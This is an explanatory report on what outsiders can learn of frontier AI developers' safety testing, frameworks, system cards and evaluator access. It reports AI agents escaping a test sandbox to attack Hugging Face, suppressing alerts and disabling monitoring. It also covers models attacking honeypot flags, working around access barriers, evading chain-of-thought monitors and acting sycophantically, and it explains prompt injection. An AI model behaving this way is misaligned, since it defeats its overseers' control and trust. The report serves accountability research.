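# What outsiders can see of AI developers' safety work: public documents, reports to regulators and access for evaluators

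## What there is to see, and who is looking

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose the protections and decide when a model is ready for use. In November 2026 much of that testing still took place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders learn about it from documents that developers publish, information that the law requires developers to give governments, and specialists to whom developers grant access. Incidents, lawsuits and employees occasionally reveal more.

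How much an outsider can learn this way depends on the question. A developer releasing a new model might publish a claim such as "our safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons." A safeguard is any measure meant to lower risk. Here the safeguards would probably be a filter that catches dangerous requests and training that makes the model refuse them.

### What lies behind one sentence

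Somebody had to test the model before the company could write that sentence. The simplest test is to send the model a set of harmful requests and count refusals. In red-teaming, testers try to trick the model with role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questions. The choice of test matters a good deal because a model can refuse the first question and answer the tenth, after the user has reworded the request a few times. Kumari describes an Anthropic research paper of 13 November 2026 which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The word "block" might therefore describe the test results accurately but not what happens when a user keeps trying.

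The raw results of a test include transcripts, failures, the number of attempts and perhaps an early run that went badly, but outsiders mostly get a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for independent checks on AI companies, points out that public information rarely lets a reader establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or held back bad findings. Companies may redact a report, which means removing specific information before publication, but even an unredacted report can rely on evidence that readers can't inspect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a document that Anthropic published in February 2026 on the risks from its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists no specific redactions that Anthropic asked the reviewers to comment on.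 Yet the document relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic gave only summaries of the results.

After testing a model, the company decides whether to release it, delay it or add another filter first. The test results are supposed to inform that decision, but outsiders often find it hard to reconstruct how they did. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's published biological tests for o1-preview, an earlier model, and could not tell whether it met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Evaluators can sometimes learn more. For a pilot review in 2025, METR saw internal evidence that Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for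 autonomy in the company's safety policy.

The last question is whether the safeguard is running. A filter may cover the public chatbot but not another version of the model, or staff may switch it off for an experiment and forget to switch it back on. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. These include internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without any public release. Outsiders can learn little about whether monitors cover internal use by testing the finished product.

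### Promise, finding and practice

An outsider who reads the sentence about biological weapons may therefore be asking what the company promises to do, what it found when it tested, or what it does day to day on every system where it matters. Keeping promises, findings and practice separate makes the rest of the subject easier to follow, because outsiders can infer little about one from evidence about another.

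Developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. They report their findings in system cards and risk reports. A system card, which some companies call a model card or a model report, is a public report issued with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, which is issued periodically, the developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are at that time. No separate document covers what developers do in practice. System cards and risk reports describe safeguards such as filters, but these descriptions are also the company's own statements.

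California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 that centres on the gap between what the company promised and what it did. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, despite having assured the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight. Bonta also wrote in the complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company can therefore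 describe its monitoring accurately even when the monitoring isn't working on a given day.

These are a plaintiff's claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that since July it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Whatever a court decides, people reading OpenAI's public assurances in the spring of 2026 had no way to check them.

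### The readers

The public and the press see what a developer chooses to publish, plus whatever leaks or comes out in court. The public cannot make a company answer a question, but it can act on what it learns. Independent researchers criticise weak tests, customers, insurers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and voters can ask for laws. Transformer argues that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know at once so that they can build defences.

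A company could not sensibly publish everything. A full set of the prompts that got past a biological filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason and also a commercial one, that details of training and computing power are valuable to competitors. The two reasons deserve different amounts of public sympathy, but an outsider often cannot tell which one explains a gap in a report.

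Evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or examine its safety claims. They can see some evidence that the public cannot, and can report a conclusion without releasing that evidence. The closest real counterpart to a check on the biological-weapons sentence is a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In October 2026 it was examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters also reported that evaluators with SecureBio's level of access need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Readers of such a review shift some of their trust from the company to the evaluator, so it matters what the evaluator was free to write.

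Two kinds of government body examine developers' safety work. Testing institutes, such as the one the United Kingdom set up in 2023, have specialists who can test a model, generally with access that the developer has agreed to give. Regulators and prosecutors may know less about the technology, but they can demand answers. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint that followed alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The difference may depend heavily on what each side counts as an incident. If the figures are roughly right, though, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public could have.

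A company's own board and staff are also readers, and in principle they are the best placed. Directors can ask for the unredacted version and can stop a release, but they depend heavily on what management shows them. That is one reason Brundage and colleagues want full audit reports to go to boards as well as executives. Staff know what the company does in practice. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an interview about outside assessments that employees "help you find your blind spots."

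*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information from AI developers. Governments would receive the most, including descriptions of training runs that are under way or planned. Information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, though a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. The general public is not a recipient. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability. They also say that a government body receiving the information must be able to keep it secret, understand it, and act on it impartially and with legal authority. They thought governments would still have to develop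 this combination of abilities.

### From the model card to the embedded evaluator

The oldest of these documents, the model card, was originally meant to be only one or two pages long. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with one. Their worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They were concerned about models that work worse for some people than for others, as commercial face recognition did for darker-skinned women, so they wanted results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and race. They hoped the cards would reach engineers, policymakers and people harmed by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They wrote that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that describing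 the training data might not be possible in practice.

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies that extended public reporting to dangerous capabilities. According to the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would publish a report for every significant new public release of a model more powerful than those then available. The report should include tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company could judge for itself what was responsible to disclose, and it did not have to report on a model it never released publicly. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

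That vagueness had consequences within two years. In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Transformer criticised both companies, but also reported that some people defended them on the grounds that the commitments did not specifically require a report on the day of release. For those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety or show that it had broken its commitments.

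At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made stronger promises. The UK government counted 16 signatories, including companies from the United States and China. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which explicitly distinguishes between what the public and "trusted actors" would see. Companies would be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", a balance that each company would again judge for itself. More detailed information should go to the trusted actors, including the company's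 home government.

From 2025, some American states and the European Union began to turn parts of these promises into legal duties. In the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, developers also began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company for a period with access to internal systems and people. Anthropic announced in October that it had started with a team from METR. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that researchers who looked at the November arrangements thought they were much narrower. OpenAI said that it expected to deepen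 the arrangements over time.

### Why it matters whether anyone can check

Suppose two companies truthfully state that their safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. The first gives outsiders no access, while the second lets an evaluator test the filter, read the logs and publish the result. The second company's statement is stronger evidence that its safeguards work, which may seem unfair to the first, since it also told the truth.

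But the reader does not know that. The reader has only the statement, and the value of a statement as evidence depends on how likely one would be to hear it if it were false. In odds form:

odds that the filter works, after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the filter works ÷ chance of the statement if it does not)

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A reader is initially 60% confident that a filter of this kind works, and expects a company with a working filter to say so 95% of the time. If nobody can check, a company with a faulty filter might say the same 80% of the time, so hearing the statement raises the reader's confidence only to about 64%. If somebody can check and publish the results, a company with a faulty filter might say it works only 20% of the time, and the same statement raises the reader's confidence to about 88%.

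A scrupulous company that has tested its filter badly will announce in good faith that the filter works, and without an outside check it will go on believing so. OpenAI's own testing failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, a mistake that Transformer suggests outside experts might have spotted. A claim that outsiders can't check deserves less trust because it may be mistaken as well as dishonest, and honest error is probably more common than deceit.

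How much the numbers move depends on the quality of the check. If the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, bad news may go unpublished, so its absence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Reuters reports that experts have a related concern about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Evaluators also take some things on trust. At the start of its 2025 pilot review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR was unable to publish the answers. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

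## System cards: what the public is told when a model is released

Developers write their own system cards and usually publish them on the day a model comes out, so outsiders can read the evidence only after the company has decided to release the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, it said it would give details of its tests in the system card at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day of the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out with the model on 22 September.

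The system cards draw on internal test results. Both companies tried to get their models to give harmful help, observed how the models behaved as agents, and ran the dangerous-capability tests that their safety frameworks call for. They then chose which results to report, reduced transcripts to percentages, and added a summary at the beginning.

OpenAI also summarised the system card in its *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven claims about Astra, mostly without numbers. It says that in realistic work settings Astra is "significantly less likely" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do something harmful that nobody asked for, such as making an unauthorised payment. The card gives two sets of figures for this claim. Without a policy on when to stop and ask the user, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of tests, against 18.8% for Sol. With such a policy, which OpenAI's product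 normally gives the model, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Both comparisons support the claim, but the improvement for ordinary users is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

Cards also change after publication. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends) does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar list of corrections. Most are trivial, such as a score that went from 70.7% to 70.6%, but Anthropic also changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", saying the new wording matched its original promise. Readers know about these edits only because both companies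 keep a changelog.

OpenAI can also update its figures on a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company set up the page to report safety metrics on an ongoing basis, because system cards describe them only at launch.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card and published one later, explaining that it considered the first release experimental. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model and so did not need one. Both companies decided for themselves that their models fell outside the normal practice. The same year, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a card until August.

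OpenAI has since published Astra's card on the day of release, and on 22 September 2026 it added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google does publish reports, but they can lack detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most new cards on his blog, complained in his post *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving the results. He found that Anthropic did the same in places.

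### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. CB-1 relates to making existing kinds of weapons, and CB-2 to making new kinds. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In the executive summary, Anthropic reasons from a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier and judged not to qualify as CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses, which limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that they are one model with different levels of safeguards.

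A reader can check some of this. Both cards are public, so anyone can compare them and see whether the verdicts are consistent. A customer can also send Opus 5.5 questions about biology and see which it refuses. But the customer uses the model with its safeguards in place, and the CB-2 verdict is about what the model could do for someone who had got past those safeguards, so refusals are very little help in checking it.

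The reader has to take the verdict on trust. The weaknesses may be real limits, or the testers may not have found the prompts that would have got round them. A biologist who knew what the weaknesses were might have a view on this, but the executive summary does not name them. It also gives no score that would have put the model over the threshold.

Judging a new model by comparing it with an old one saves work, and is reasonable if the company judged the old one correctly. If it did not, the mistake carries over to each later model. Several modest differences can also add up to a large one that nobody tests for directly. Mowshowitz noticed the same method in the card for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. In his article *Claude Opus 5*, he accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos should get the same verdict as Mythos. He is less happy with Anthropic's autonomy tests, which are saturated,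 meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. He thinks this leaves Anthropic "going on vibes".

For two other risks, the Opus 5.5 summary refers to evidence that it does not itself contain. On the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, it cites Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which has more than 60 pages on the subject. On the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with it, Anthropic writes that its own measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination."

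The card includes METR's summary of its part in that external testing. To test the model's capabilities, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses, and set the model five tasks. METR worked unpaid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR also states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The phrase "consistent with" may therefore be accurate, but it is a weaker claim than "METR confirmed it", which is how a hurried reader might take it. The introduction to Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says only that external evaluators, including METR and a group named Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

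### GPT-6 Astra and staying within limits

Many of the new tests in the Astra card check whether the model respects limits on what it may do. OpenAI had good reason to test this, because difficult problems from ExploitGym were central to the July attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which an AI model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

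After the attack, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software that runs the test, where the model is not supposed to look. This flag was a honeypot, a decoy used to test whether a model would go after it. It was easier to reach than the real flag, but still difficult. With its normal safeguards off and its reasoning effort at maximum, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

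Another test gave the models ordinary office tasks in which they ran into a barrier they were supposed to respect, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that safeguards in the real product would plausibly stop many of these attempts. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the answers from it.

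OpenAI also simulated its own staff using Astra for coding, with more than 54,000 internal tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour on the same tasks.

This last result is hard to interpret because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the model's chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before and between its actions. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. So Astra may misbehave less, or it may misbehave in ways that are harder for the monitor to detect. The honeypot result favours the first explanation, since an attack on a planted target should leave traces whatever the model writes in its notes. OpenAI also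 notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, someone who read only that the flags had halved would not know about this uncertainty.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unfavourable finding alongside the favourable one and including it among the seven claims at the top of the card. Publishing both also lets readers check the simulation result by comparing one part of the card with another. Outsiders cannot rerun the tasks, which are internal to OpenAI. They could plant honeypots for the released version of Astra, but that version has safeguards that OpenAI switched off for its own tests.

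### What "99% blocked" leaves out

In its text on the honeypot, OpenAI gives percentages without the number of runs behind them, so readers can't judge how reliable they are. If Astra ignored the honeypot in all of 20 runs, it might still attack one time in ten, but an attack rate that high would be very unlikely if it ignored the honeypot in all of 1,000 runs.

The same problem affects the commonest kind of claim in a system card, such as "our filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests". This might mean 1 failure in 100 tests or 10 failures in 1,000. The failure rate is 1% in both cases, but the second is much better evidence. One standard way to see the difference is the Wilson interval, a range of true failure rates that would fit the result reasonably well:

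limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the failure rate in the test, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Failure rate in the test | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | 1% | about 0.2% to 5.5% |
| 10 failures in 1,000 | 1% | about 0.5% to 1.8% |

Suppose people send the filter 10,000 dangerous requests. About 550 would get through at the top of the first interval, and about 180 at the top of the second. If a company omits the number of tests, readers can't tell which case applies. When testing finds no failures, the true failure rate could, as a rule of thumb, be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, which is 6% after 50 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

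Even a narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance. It is reliable only if the tests are independent and resemble what real attackers will try. If a company generates 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 ideas, it learns less than it would from 1,000 independent prompts.

Astra's results on prompt injection add a further complication, because two tests measured success differently. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. OpenAI reports that the defence's success rate on its internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but again does not give the number of attacks in the text. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a different test with 1,810 selected attacks. In that test, the estimated chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from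 27.0% for Sol.

On its own, the first result would suggest that the problem is almost solved, while the second would not. Both can be correct because the attacks were different, and because the first figure is an average over single queries while the second allows the attacker to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

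### Three reports against a checklist

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting this kind of information about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its first version has 28 criteria. Under these criteria, a developer should report, among other things, how many questions the test had, how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the result is, how it graded the answers and how well human experts do.

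Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. The researchers rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled disagreements together. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

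OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, but only 8 of 22 for another test in the same report. By the same measure, Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. If the best example of each practice across the three reports is counted, the companies together at least partially met 16 of 23 criteria. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had published, which makes secrecy a poor excuse for omitting it.

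Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so the reader learned that the model had improved and not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

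OpenAI gave o3 and its earlier model o1 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on the version they recommended, in which the model has to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden the progress between the two models. OpenAI did mention that it had used the single-answer format, but only readers who knew the test well would have seen why that mattered.

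None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company showed an example question, which is a particular problem for private tests. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether Anthropic's set of 33 questions about biological weapons required the model to recall facts or plan something. No company fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, although the choice of prompts, tools and computing time can change a score a lot. No company said concretely what results would have led it to a different conclusion. It is also unclear what results would have changed the CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5.

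Companies may have legitimate reasons for some of these gaps. A published example question might help an attacker, or end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with sensitive details, such as the name of the pathogen, removed. If a company can't publish how it ran a test, they suggest it give the full details to an independent party, which could then publicly confirm that the company followed good practice.

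The study covers only three reports and one kind of danger, and it looks only at benchmarks. Its authors had all helped to write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own idea of a good report. They chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little to score. The 2025 results therefore make the industry's reporting look better than it was, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed over time.

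### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM is mostly about the test. A reader may also want to know who ran it, who paid for it and how much of the system the evaluators could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluation reports include this information and examined how often they did.

Researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. On each of nine items, a report got 0 points for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage. The researchers judged only how much each report disclosed, not how good the testing was. For example, a report could get full marks for the item on review by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

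The reports averaged 0.86 out of 2. They did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25), but very badly on the access and resources that testers had (0.35). They did worst on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and paid, so readers generally could not tell whether the testers had a reason to go easy on the company.

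The scores also allow a rough comparison between developers, including some whose cards get less attention than those of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Developer | Report | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 paper | 1.44 |
| Meta | Llama 3 paper | 1.11 |
| OpenAI | o1 system card | 0.89 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 card | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V3 report | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 report | 0.22 |
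| Mistral (France) | 2023 report | 0.22 |

The ranking is only a rough guide to how the companies compare. A Google DeepMind report had the highest score of all 20, but the company's card for Gemma 2 got only 0.56. Scores varied almost as much within that one company as between companies. The models are also long out of date.

Outside evaluators were not reliably better at this than developers. Two reports by the UK's testing institute scored 1.25, but three by METR scored between 0.78 and 0.89, and all three got zero for integrity. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 begins by stating that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text, then describes the access. These few lines supply most of what was missing before.

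Readers notice the length of a system card, though a longer card doesn't necessarily disclose more. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that OpenAI does not produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes with every release, and called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" by comparison. A long card gives critics more to work with, but it also makes an awkward result easier to miss.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies' disclosures more broadly. Academic researchers score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use its models. In the 2025 edition the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies they had not scored before.

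## Safety frameworks and risk reports: promises, evidence and outside review

Readers may learn from a system card that a new model can help people make a known biological weapon. The company's safety framework sets out what it had promised to do in that case. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

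The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR examined sets capability thresholds for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds and promises not to deploy a High model without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model might help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI promises safeguards for such a model even during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the scenarios behind the thresholds.

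Other frameworks are similar in outline, but six of the twelve leave out at least one of the parts that METR looked for:

| Part of the framework | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 |
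| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |

Thorough testing is the rarest of these commitments, although the thresholds depend on it.

### What would count as a breach

Small differences in wording partly determine whether an outsider could show that a company had broken its framework. For example, xAI's framework outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" to make its models safer, so xAI could use none of them without violating that statement.

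OpenAI's promise is firmer, because the company states without qualification that it does not deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so outsiders who thought the safeguards were weak would struggle to show that it had broken the promise. They would probably need an internal document in which OpenAI itself concluded that the safeguards weren't good enough.

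Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), commits to outside review more firmly for some models than for others. In the introduction, Anthropic says it will "aim to" have credible outsiders review its risk reports. For models that can dramatically speed up research, it says without that qualifier that it will publish risk reports subject to outside review. If no review took place, Anthropic would clearly have broken its word only for a model past that threshold, and Anthropic decides which models are past it.

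A deadline is much easier to check. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and the second in mid-August, so it seems to have narrowly kept this promise. Outsiders can check this from the publication dates, but they can't judge the quality of the reports that way.

Even a precise promise helps outsiders only if they can find out whether the company kept it. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in the online change log for its framework that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either lapse themselves. Anthropic then extended the limit to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company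 can rewrite a promise it has found hard to keep.

The wording of a threshold is sometimes unclear. Version 3.0 has a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Progress also depends on things like computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast. A model could therefore cross the threshold on the first reading but not the second. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities, and it later applied that measure to Claude Opus 5.5.

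### Marking the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state the probability and severity of the largest risk it would accept, then turn that limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a test of biological skill, its filter must stop a certain share of attacks. If the company can't meet the second threshold, it should pause.

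The researchers published a score for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, along with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore see how the researchers reached it.

Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian company, came bottom with 8%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

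| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Much of what a typical company leaves out already appears in a competitor's documents, as was also true of the system cards that Reed and colleagues scored. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

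No company scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For major steps such as a pause in development, most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though the researchers note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

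The low scores need some context. Nuclear operators have had decades to write their procedures, and Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, was also the lead author of the scheme used to score the frameworks. The study assesses only what companies wrote down, so a company that ignored a precise framework would outscore one that followed a vague one. Anthropic replaced its top-scoring framework about two months later.

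Frameworks give governments little information that the public doesn't also get. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. Anthropic goes somewhat further in version 3.0 of its framework. For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons, it promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to share its recommendations for early detection and response with policymakers. The public can't tell whether Anthropic has done this unless the officials mention it.

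### A wider set of grades

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade nine companies on the American school scale. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores as 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind, on a scale that runs to 4.3 for an A+. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

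Companies scored higher on information sharing than on safety frameworks or "existential safety", which covers the most extreme dangers. The best grade for information sharing was B+, and no company failed. For safety frameworks the best grade was B−, and two companies failed. In existential safety no company scored above D+, and six of the nine failed.

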